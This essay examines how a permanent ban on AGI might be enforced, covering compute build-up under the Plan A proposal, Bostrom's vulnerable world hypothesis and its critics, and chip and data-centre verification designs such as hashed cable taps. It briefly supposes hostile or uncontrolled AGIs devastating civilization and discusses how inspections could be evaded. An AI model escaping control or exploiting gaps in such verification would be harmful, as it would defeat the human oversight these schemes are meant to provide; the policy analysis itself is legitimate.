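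Public attitudes would matter as much as inspectors. The advocate expects a world that adopted these rules to regard AI development with something like the disgust people feel for nuclear weapons, which would keep money and talent away. If a pivotal act imposed the ban, many people might resent the enforcer and admire those who resisted. Even with consent, the advocate expects the stigma and the rules to break down eventually in most cases. Other sciences will have advanced by then, leaving less time than before. An eventual breakdown is acceptable if the halt needs to last only a few decades, but a permanent ban would need a permanent freeze.

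### What happens to idle chips if the ban collapses

A ban can also make its own collapse more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson criticises the part of Plan A that holds back AI methods while data centres keep growing. The world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040, but the deal would forbid using it to race towards superintelligence. If the deal then collapsed, governments and companies could switch all of that compute to AI research at once.

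Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than without the deal, so one that would have taken a year might take two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and might take less than a day. The project's best guess for the effect of a tenfold cut in compute is a factor of six, which would make the explosions 36 and about 1,300 times faster.

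Inspectors would therefore have to react faster the longer the arrangement lasted. If they needed a month to confirm a breach, they could stop an explosion that took a year but not one that took a day. A permanent ban would face the same problem if it left present AI services running and let their data centres expand. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grew at that rate, it would be about 100 times larger in five years.

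Plan A's answer is the threat of mutually assured compute destruction, which Zvi also notes in a survey of reactions to the plan. This protects the world only if someone acts in time and destroys nearly all the compute. The reviewer of *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that the speed of an intelligence explosion is the main danger. The reviewer argues that researchers would be better prepared for one after spending the years of the deal learning how to align AI, and that people and AIs would have some influence over how fast it went. This argument is weaker for a ban that also stopped safety research, because people would then be no better prepared for a faster explosion.

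A ban could avoid the build-up by restricting chips instead. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a version of Plan A that keeps compute scarce and lets methods improve slowly, and thought this would often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Dismantling the chip supply chain would go further. The commenter who proposed it expected that if the agreement collapsed, people would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the factories and train advanced AIs again, and governments could revive the agreement in that time.

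Plan A does the opposite and lets the open projects grow through compute. The AI Futures Project explains that new methods spread to covert projects but new chips do not, so growing through compute keeps the open projects ahead of any hidden ones. It would also like to find out how to encourage methods that work only at large scale, since these would be of little use to a small secret group.

An enforcer of a permanent ban doesn't have to keep open AI projects ahead of secret ones, so it doesn't need a growing stock of AI chips. Removing those chips would make a collapse of the ban much less sudden, but the enforcer would still have to hold back progress in AI methods.

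## Is this the ubiquitous surveillance of the vulnerable world hypothesis?

If inspectors ever had to reach private homes, the ban would begin to resemble a system Nick Bostrom described in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom asks what the world would have to do if somebody discovered a cheap and easy way to devastate it. In his most extreme answer, everybody on Earth wears a camera. Whether a ban on AGI would need anything like that depends on what kind of danger AGI poses.

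### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn, with no way of putting them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

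Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a drop in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than 7.5% of the world's population.

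The semi-anarchic default condition, which describes the world today, has three features:

- Limited preventive policing: states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance: the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security interests are at stake.
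- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to make a bomb from a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object.

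Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If he convinced President Roosevelt to close the university physics departments, the expelled students would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Foreign scientists would discover it for themselves. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but fragments of glass would remain scattered across the landscape. The police would raid homes, pay informers, monitor people continuously and perhaps execute anyone they caught with forbidden materials.

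This is the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb from the ruins. The survivors still remember how to make one, so the danger returns once their descendants can make glass and electricity again.

### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are only one way a technology could devastate the world. Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability by who does the damage and why.

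| Type | Who causes the devastation | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Responsible people who overlook a hidden risk | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | More caution, if nobody reckless follows |
| 1 | A few destructive people among the many who have the means | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing |
| 2a | A few powerful actors with strong incentives | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first survives | Global governance |
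| 2b | A great many people who each do slight damage for ordinary reasons | "Worse global warming": the climate warms by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | Global governance |

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use relative to the harm it does. If five people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same five people could make a germ that killed billions, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

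Type-0 covers only disasters that come from bad luck rather than rivalry, so the people responsible would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination. Bostrom's example of a near miss is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Physicists expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, physicists had also calculated that the bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

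Bostrom then changes the story so that the physicists find a 1% chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and need ten more years of study to settle the question. They would want to wait, but might go ahead because they feared a German bomb. That would be a Type-2a vulnerability, even though nobody wanted to destroy anything.

### The two remedies

Stopping all invention would remove the danger, but Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He favours avoiding particularly dangerous research, such as enriching uranium with lasers, and speeding up protective technologies. A permanent ban on AGI would be a similarly limited restriction, but a freeze on all computing progress would be closer to the general stagnation he rejects.

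Changing people's motives would help with Type-2a, where a few governments matter, but much less with Type-1. Nobody knows whether a new technology would devastate civilization in the hands of one destructive person or only in the hands of many thousands, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude in that number as roughly equally likely. Halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization if they could, lowers their number by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. That is 10% of a range spanning three orders or 5% of a range spanning six, so he expects a halving to reduce the Type-1 risk by only about that much.

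Bostrom concludes that only preventive policing and global governance could protect against such dangers in general. Preventive policing would stop individuals and small groups, including those whom no punishment could deter. Global governance would make states cooperate when they had strong reasons not to. Protecting against some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

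### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive preventive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If something looks suspicious, the AI sends the recording to a "freedom officer" in one of several huge monitoring stations. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police.

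People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them, as in most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose. He also mentions a milder version in which only people listed as "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags.

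Bostrom writes that if the surveillance system cost about $140 a person each year, it could cover the world for less than 1% of world GDP. With Worldometer's 2019 population of 7.81 billion, the total would be $1.09 trillion. That is 1.2% of the almost $88 trillion that the World Economic Forum's *Chart of the Day* (2020) gives for world GDP in 2019. But it is 0.8% of the $133 trillion that the World Bank's *The size of the world economy in 2019* gives at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices between countries.

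Bostrom's claim therefore holds at purchasing power parity but not at market exchange rates, where the limit would be about $113 a person. Market rates are the better guide for cameras and computers bought on world markets, and purchasing power parity for local wages. The difference matters little to his argument, because $140 is an assumed future price, not an estimate of the system's cost. But in a country with a GDP of $1,000 a person, the system would cost 14% of GDP each year, so richer countries would probably have to pay for much of it.

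### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom does not recommend building the panopticon. He says the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, the stronger the reason. Other considerations might outweigh it, and he doesn't judge the overall balance. He says little about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, but he mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual.

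Bostrom claims that a general ability to cope with Type-1 technologies would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", but he does not extend this to every vulnerability. In the global warming example, governments could punish polluters afterwards, and it would not matter if a few escaped. For Type-2a, better domestic surveillance might even increase the danger, because governments with more control over their own people have fought bloodier wars.

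Bostrom suggests starting with targeted measures where they would work. For example, governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain biology laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else needed a DNA synthesis machine. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may be temporary. The chip inspections in the draft treaty are also targeted, because they concentrate on factories, data centres and a relatively small number of researchers.

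His argument's support for a ban on AGI is also limited in another way. It favours the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of, such as blowing up a city. Many people want more capable AI, and few think publishing a better training method is comparable to mass murder. Unless opinion changed a great deal, a ban on research would need powers that his argument does not directly support.

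### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom argues that governments might not have time to build such a system if they waited until a black ball appeared. Somebody could read a new scientific paper and post instructions for turning its results into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond, while the system would take many years to build. He suggests that governments could build it in advance and use little of its power until they needed it.

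The danger is that anyone who took control of the system could abuse it. Bostrom quotes a warning by Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities may switch on only with a warrant. The authorities might obey the law for years, but the cameras would still be there when less scrupulous people came to power. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism", and accepts that building it is risky even if nobody intends to use it for oppression.

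Bostrom's answer is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate. Each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and other details removed where possible. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to surveillance that is effective and fairly hard to misuse.

The number of permissions required for a search strongly affects how often abuses succeed and how often legitimate searches are blocked. Suppose five parties each have an independent 10% chance of approving an abuse and a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a legitimate search. If all five must agree, an abuse succeeds 0.001% of the time, but at least one party blocks a legitimate search 41% of the time. If any three are enough, each kind of error happens about 0.9% of the time. This benefit depends on the parties being independent.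 After a pivotal act, they might all depend on whoever owned the AGI, and requiring their permission would then offer little protection.

Bostrom leaves open how likely structured transparency is to work in practice. It might have flaws that nobody notices at first, or encourage other governments to copy the surveillance without the safeguards. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times could reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it kept a government from building a worse one in a crisis. Even if it increased that risk, he thinks this might be worth accepting to prevent Type-1 catastrophes.

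### Where AGI fits

Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence could be a real case of a Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks. He also lists AI among the technologies that might give states a strong reason to attack first.

This classification fits well as long as building an AGI requires thousands of rare chips, because only governments and large companies can get them. The chips then limit who can build an AGI much as fissile material limits who can build a nuclear bomb. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, knew such a simple way to make a crude bomb that he refused to describe it. Anyone using it would still need plutonium, which is hard to make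 and which governments control. Inspectors can concentrate on the few who have enough chips to train a large AI model. The main difficulty is getting powerful governments to accept inspection, and cameras on ordinary citizens would not help with that.

AGI also has a Type-0 element, because developers might mistakenly believe that a system was safe. By Bostrom's definition, the danger is Type-0 if they would have launched it even if they had all been able to coordinate, and Type-2a if they would have preferred to wait but feared a rival. A ban on rivals could remove the pressure to race, but it would not protect the world from a mistake by the enforcer, who might already be running an AGI.

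If an AGI came to need only common devices, the danger would be closer to Type-1. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If only 20 organisations could build an AGI, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of wanting destruction, the chance that any of them did would be 0.002%. If 30 million people could build one, about 30 of them would want destruction at the same rate. Scher's rough range for the number of people with basic technical training in AI includes 30 million.

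The number of dangerous people could be much larger than with easy nukes, because someone might build an AGI out of curiosity, greed or overconfidence and then lose control of it, whereas people who destroy a city with a bomb usually mean to. If one in a thousand of those 30 million people tried to build one, there would be 30,000 attempts. Punishment might deter many of these people, since most would not want to die or go to prison, but it would not deter those who thought their AGI would make them too powerful to punish.

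### What would change the classification

The answer depends most on how much computing power it takes to train an AGI compared with what ordinary people own. The earlier estimates of when ordinary people might own enough range from a few years to more than a century, depending mainly on how far a ban slows research. If an AGI's weights leaked, other groups could have an AGI much sooner, because they would need only enough hardware to run it.

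The answer also depends on how much harm one AGI could do. If the enforcer could usually contain a hostile AGI, the world might survive several attempts. But if a single AGI could devastate civilization, AGI would become a Type-1 danger long before people could build it at home. Like five people with a sufficiently deadly germ, five people with a few racks of chips in a warehouse would be enough to cause the catastrophe.

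Even then, inspectors would not have to watch everyone, because they could still control the sale of chips and search for hidden clusters. Bostrom considers restricting access to materials an excellent way to reduce some dangers, but useless once the ingredients are everywhere. Universal surveillance would therefore be justified only if a small group could build a devastating AGI with equipment that almost everyone owns.

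The classification could also change back. Bostrom says that a vulnerability closes when protection becomes affordable, or when technology regresses so far that people can no longer do the damage. He would like uranium to become harder to enrich, but doubts that such targeted regress is possible. Dismantling the chip supply chain would be a deliberate attempt at regress, and redesigning consumer chips so they could not train AI would have a similar effect. If neither protection nor regress is possible, Bostrom says, the world becomes permanently vulnerable. In that case, a ban on an AGI that people could build at home would need permanent surveillance.

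Freedom tags might not be the right kind of surveillance, however. According to Bostrom, the chance of intercepting someone depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from permitted activities. A camera could recognise somebody assembling glass and metal into a bomb, but somebody training an AGI might start a program and leave it running for months on a computer that looked like any other. Bostrom expects the tags to capture everything people type and have on their screens, but an unattended program doesn't have to display anything. Inspectors would get more useful evidence from inside the computer.

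Universal surveillance might also struggle to win support in time. Bostrom expects that in the easy-nukes world, many people would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter once a few great cities had been destroyed. For dangers without such clear evidence, he thinks people may never become willing to act. If Yudkowsky is right that the first failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would leave no survivors, there might be no comparable disaster to persuade people before it was too late.

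### Is the danger really growing?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which discussed the paper before its journal publication, Hanson (2018) said he had never seen data showing such a trend, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly's remark that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who found that the deadliest weapons had become far more powerful, but that nuclear weapons had about the same theoretical lethality per dollar as AK-47 rifles, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

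One of Hanson's readers objected that thieves do not pay a weapon's development costs. The objection matters more for AI than for bombs, because a thief can copy a model's weights without taking them away from their owner.

Nielsen gives a reason not to rely too much on past trends. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and somebody with a little oxygen and a strong spark might set fire to most of the planet. The inhabitants would see no growing danger in their records until one of them understood the chemistry. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but his point requires only that such a planet be possible.

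Nielsen calls such cheap and simple methods of mass destruction "recipes for ruin". The opposite view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that civilization is extremely unlikely to discover capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable. He says he assumed something like this for most of his life and now doubts it. He thinks many people who work on advanced technology accept it without giving an argument.

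At least some of the data Hanson wanted exists for AGI. Better methods and cheaper chips are making AI capabilities more affordable, but this doesn't show that small groups are doing more harm with them. Hanson's objection is therefore weaker against inspecting hardware now than against building universal surveillance for a danger that home computers may never pose.

Hanson also complains that Bostrom looked for new benefits of stronger governance but not for new dangers. He cites the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law, and fears that unlikely but extreme scenarios are a poor guide to policy. An equally unlikely scenario could support less governance, and it may be very hard to weigh the two. Bostrom gives no overall verdict, so he could accept much of this. But anyone who uses his paper to justify a permanent ban has to weigh the dangers of stronger governance against its benefits,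 which he did not do.

### Finding dangerous inventions in advance

The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the idea that people draw inventions blindly. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he recommends mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. Researchers could then look for dangerous branches before anyone reached them. Such a map may seem hopelessly complicated, but he says a car seems that way to its owner too, and a good mechanic can usually repair it without knowing the details of every part.

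Nielsen grants that Bostrom's call for more risk assessment could include such a map. Bostrom notes that risk assessment helps only if it leads to some other measure, and that it can increase the danger by revealing what to build. Nielsen believes that early warnings about AI had this effect, inspiring several power-seeking people to found what are now leading AI companies.

AGI is already a recognized risk, so the vulnerable world hypothesis adds little to the case for taking it seriously. A more detailed map of possible technologies could help an enforcer decide which research to restrict, and might show whether AGI could ever run on common devices. The map would have to remain secret, because it would be equally useful to someone trying to break the ban.

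### Surveillance that makes enemies or breaks down

Ćirković also thinks that Bostrom pays too little attention to why people join the apocalyptic residual, the group who want to destroy civilization. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of them. He names this cause after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Surveillance could then create a vicious circle, with tighter control radicalising more people who need watching.

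His main evidence is a novel, together with scholarly work on totalitarian movements, so the size of the effect is unknown. On Bostrom's assumptions, even doubling the apocalyptic residual would raise the Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10%, which very effective surveillance might more than offset. The effect could be larger for an imposed ban on AGI. People who hated the enforcer could support a secret project without wanting civilization to end, and might believe they were freeing their country.

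Manheim (2020) argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that useful technologies can together make civilization fragile, even if none of them is a black ball. Preventive policing would not reduce this danger. Suppose a system fails whenever any of its parts fails, and each part *i* has an independent chance *F*ᵢ of failing. The chance that the whole system fails is then 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ). With 100 parts that each have a 1% chance of failing, that chance is about 63%.

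Real systems can be worse, because many parts may depend on the same thing. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory. Manheim sees the same problem in computing, where processors from different manufacturers shared the Spectre security flaw because they used the same technique to save time.

Worldwide monitoring could be fragile in the same way. If every computer had the same kind of chip to prevent AI training, one design flaw could disable the protection everywhere. Using several designs would reduce that risk but give evaders more designs to search for weaknesses.

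### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could prevent catastrophes while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He calls this goal "provably beneficial surveillance". He uses "provably" to mean with very strong guarantees, since nobody could give a mathematical proof about the whole of society. He prefers this goal to the more familiar one of provably safe AI, which protects people only if those who build superintelligence choose to make it safe.

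He points out that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens. Yet technology companies and the US National Security Agency seem to have done much less harm with their information than he would have predicted in 2000. He also notes that the designers of most surveillance systems have allowed little outside oversight and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives, so there should be room for improvement. These observations are encouraging, but they don't yet show how to design a safer system. Apple also has competitors and is subject to laws, which may not be true of whoever enforces a worldwide ban.

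Hobson and Corry (2023), who study security and existential risk, call the vulnerable world hypothesis the most dramatic example so far of where an uncritical use of security thinking can lead. In *Existential security*, they object to treating humanity as a single thing to protect, because somebody has to decide what humanity's interests are. They fear that a "global security elite" acting within existing international hierarchies would decide.

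They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an army about to invade, while a risk is a condition that might make harm possible later. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but the conditions that might contribute to a future disaster have no obvious limit. A ban on AGI could easily expand in this way, from giant data centres to research and then to ordinary computers.

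Ćirković replies that Hobson and Corry partly misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat, and that something like the panopticon might be necessary if the world were unlucky enough. This is a fair reading of Bostrom's paper, but it assumes that somebody estimates the threat accurately. Under a permanent ban, much of the evidence would be secret, and the people who held it would have reason to exaggerate the danger if their powers depended on it.

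## How intrusive would the monitoring be, and could machines do it?

Inspectors who check only chips and data centres do not need to film anyone. But the machines they would inspect also process people's conversations with AI systems about their health, work and politics. Much of the argument over whether chip inspection amounts to a surveillance state is about who could read those conversations.

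### Are AI chips like uranium?

In 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz denied that anyone was proposing a global surveillance state. He said governments would monitor data centres rather than people, and cited a design by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit as evidence that they could do this without invading privacy. A critic replied that Shavit had offered only an outline, with a list of problems that engineers would have to solve first. The critic also expected governments to choose whichever system gave them the most information, and to make it more invasive once developers could train models over the internet.

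One specialist, who had a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, thinks supporters of controls are wrong to compare AI chips to uranium, as they often do. Uranium has two main large-scale uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track the uranium without monitoring people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless uses, so inspectors would have to look at what people were doing with them to identify the dangerous uses. The specialist spent months looking for a way to detect those uses while keeping nearly all the others private, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

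This objection applies mainly to a ban that leaves AI services running. If an enforcer destroyed the chips or switched them off, the data centres would contain no conversations to read.

### Or like controlled medicines?

The argument resumed in July 2026 with the release of Plan A, the proposal for a temporary deal between the United States and China. Several critics called its chip rules Orwellian, and Scott Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten. Under these rules, chip factories and their customers would register with the government and admit inspectors, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would also register, and those that trained AI would have to publish basic facts about their work and be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually the chips would carry software that let either government halt them at any time.

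Alexander compares this with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories register and admit inspectors, pharmacies have to guard their stock, and every sale goes into a database that doctors across the state can consult. The rules cause extra paperwork, missed prescriptions and sometimes severe shortages, but he doesn't think they have turned the country into a dystopia. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden, and raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent. By his figures, the price of computing power falls 30% a year, which would offset a 5% increase in less than two months.

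The comparison works well for factories and warehouses but less well for a ban on AGI, because patients with a prescription can buy Xanax legally and the ban would have no such exception. Alexander's other example, cocaine, may be closer. He notes that banning it led to unannounced police raids, street searches, sniffer dogs at airports and powerful cartels. Those problems came from enforcing the law against people who wanted the drug badly enough to break it, and some governments would want an AGI at least as badly.

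Alexander's defence also covers only a limited period. In his introduction to Plan A for Astral Codex Ten, he writes that cheap measures can slow the progress of chips and algorithms, but that stopping it entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. Plan A is supposed to end before governments face that choice, but they would have to face it under a permanent ban.

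### The American chip rules of January 2026

Alexander's best evidence that chip controls can be unobtrusive is that the United States already has some. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration introduced them in January 2026, and hardly anyone noticed. Chipmakers must identify their customers as thoroughly as a bank would, and show that those customers identify their own customers just as thoroughly. They must also certify how well these indirect customers protect the chips from theft, and certify that customers have promised not to disclose the weights of any AI trained on the chips without telling the US government. An independent laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the maker reports.

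As far as Alexander knows, none of the people who warned that Plan A would end human freedom had objected to these rules. But he says the rules were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, and Americans may care less about conditions on sales to a rival than about similar conditions on data centres at home. The part of Plan A that worries its more careful critics is that officials could see what a chip is computing, and none of the five rules would let them do that.

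### What taps on AI traffic would reveal

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would put taps on the optical cables that carry data in and out of AI chips, so that each government could check what the other's data centres were doing. The critical post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that governments could then easily read almost everything. Plan A is based on a forecast that most of the economy will run on AI by the 2030s. People would use AI to manage companies, design products and plan election campaigns, and the data from all this work would pass through the taps in readable form. The post compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer.

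Plan A does include some protection, in the form of limits on "zero data retention", under which a company does not store what users type or what the AI answers. The critic describes three tiers:

| What companies may do with the data | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of the total if every tier were full |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nothing | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| Keep nothing, but only with some probability | 100 million | 0.1% |
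| Keep everything | 100 billion | 99.9% |

If all three tiers were full, only one chip in a million would offer full privacy, and the critic adds that it would be running a comparatively weak AI. The shares would be higher in the early years. If the same caps applied to the 200 million H100-equivalents that Plan A has in 2029, about half of those chips could offer at least partial privacy. That share would shrink as the world built more chips, so the protection would weaken as people came to depend more on AI.

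The critic also complains that nothing would make governments keep the promise. Plan A has an elaborate system of threats to stop either country from leaving the deal, but none to stop them from quietly dropping the privacy rules. A commenter argued more generally that any plan that limits AI without concentrating power could be changed to also give more power to those who carry it out, and that they would always have reason to prefer the changed version. Scott Alexander shares some of this worry, and says that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and leave out those that spread it.

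One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would be worse if countries raced or fought instead, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would see less of what they did. A government that might abandon the privacy rules under Plan A might also become authoritarian under any other plan. The author also thought Plan A would still work reasonably well with much more zero data retention, so the caps do not seem essential.

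The author conceded that there is a serious case that Plan S, the indefinite halt, would be less frightening in this respect. This is compatible with the review's judgment that Plan S would need massive and intrusive surveillance to slow research tenfold, because the two judgments concern different people. With weaker AI, fewer private conversations would pass through data centres. The burden would fall instead on researchers, whose work inspectors would have to examine more closely and for longer.

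### Fingerprints instead of transcripts

A tap on a data centre's cables doesn't have to give inspectors the data passing through them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would compute a hash of the traffic, which is a short string of characters calculated from the data. Changing a single letter of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody can work out the data from the hash. Inspectors would collect only the hashes. They could later pick one and demand the data behind it, and the operator couldn't substitute something harmless because the hash would not match.

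The data would then go to a sealed facility for checking. As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains, the two sides agree in advance on the format of the facility's report, so that the report reveals nothing beyond what they agreed to. The facility examines only a random sample, so most conversations would never enter it. But if inspectors sampled one conversation in a thousand, a frequent user who had a thousand conversations a year would have a 63% chance of having at least one checked that year.

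Tapping the connections between a data centre and the outside world would probably cost little. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates the cost at less than 0.01% of the price of the site. However, the traffic on these connections includes users' messages. Taps on the much heavier traffic between chips inside the data centre would be harder to build.

The design conflicts with privacy tiers that promise zero data retention, because the operator must keep the readable data for as long as the inspectors might ask for it. Users would have some protection from foreign inspectors but none from the company, or from a government that could order the company to open its records. A short deadline for challenges would help. If inspectors had to choose their samples within a day, the operator could then delete everything else.

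The sealed facility might also leak. Suppose shielding limited secret transmissions to a thousand bits a second. Stealing a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 250 years, so the model would be safe. But a spy could steal a thousand-character message in eight seconds, and more than ten thousand of them a day, so the limit may do very little to protect the company's customers.

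A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed facility unnecessary. The operator would prove mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing the data. MIRI's working draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, treats such proofs as a second option once the technology matures. In one experiment with very small models, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the original computation. The experimenter thought that checking only about one word in a billion might make this feasible, but other specialists pointed out that proofs for long conversations would take far more computation. If the technique becomes practical, it will weaken the specialist's conclusion that inspectors cannot separate dangerous uses from private ones, though it would still work only on chips the inspectors knew about.

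### Can governments see all this already?

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objected to Plan A on broader grounds. He argued that the state has caused more of history's horrors than commerce has, and that Plan A would give governments tools such as network taps with too little thought about how they might abuse them. Its verification system would detect countries that broke the deal, but would not prevent officials from misusing it. If AI companies have too much power, he wrote, just transferring it to someone else will not solve the problem.

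The AI Futures Project team replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the US government can already see what happens inside data centres. The President can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, or use export controls to stop it from releasing a model. On this view, the taps spread power out because other governments and the public would learn what only the US government can find out today.

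The public would mostly learn about research. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that under Plan A, everyone could see nearly anything that one AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs. Publishing this would help outsiders catch a company or government secretly training an AI to serve its own ends, but it would not stop an official from reading users' conversations.

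Several readers thought the team had understated the difference between having a power and being able to use it easily. One said that a president who seized a company would use up much political capital and might lose in court. Another, commenting under the earlier critique, noted that the US government can currently compel a company to disclose conversations if the government has good reason to think they contain evidence of a crime. An official without a good reason has to lie to the company to get them. Direct access through the hardware would bypass the company and its lawyers, leaving the company no chance to refuse.

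This seems to me the stronger side of the argument.

The team is right about what governments could do, but a power is less dangerous if officials must give something up to use it, and do so in front of witnesses, than if they can use it secretly. The team also conceded that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a drawback for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

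Private companies already watch their users too. Astral Codex Ten recounts that before a shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company decided the case fell below its threshold. People who want to avoid this scrutiny can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, but Plan A would end the training of new ones. One commenter thought this a small loss, because few people use them and governments will probably restrict them anyway. The critic compared open-weight models to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it, since using it is no longer grounds for suspicion once enough ordinary people do, and everyone else can switch to it if they need to.

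Other objections were about principle. In Mowshowitz's survey, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the writer Ramez Naam says that the plan violates the spirit of the constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He grants that its intentions are anti-authoritarian but thinks its proposals are not. Mowshowitz answers that the war on drugs, tax reporting and the response to Covid all restricted liberty more than the plan would, in countries that remained largely free. Those examples show that a country can stay largely free under intrusive rules, but not that it can keep adding them indefinitely.

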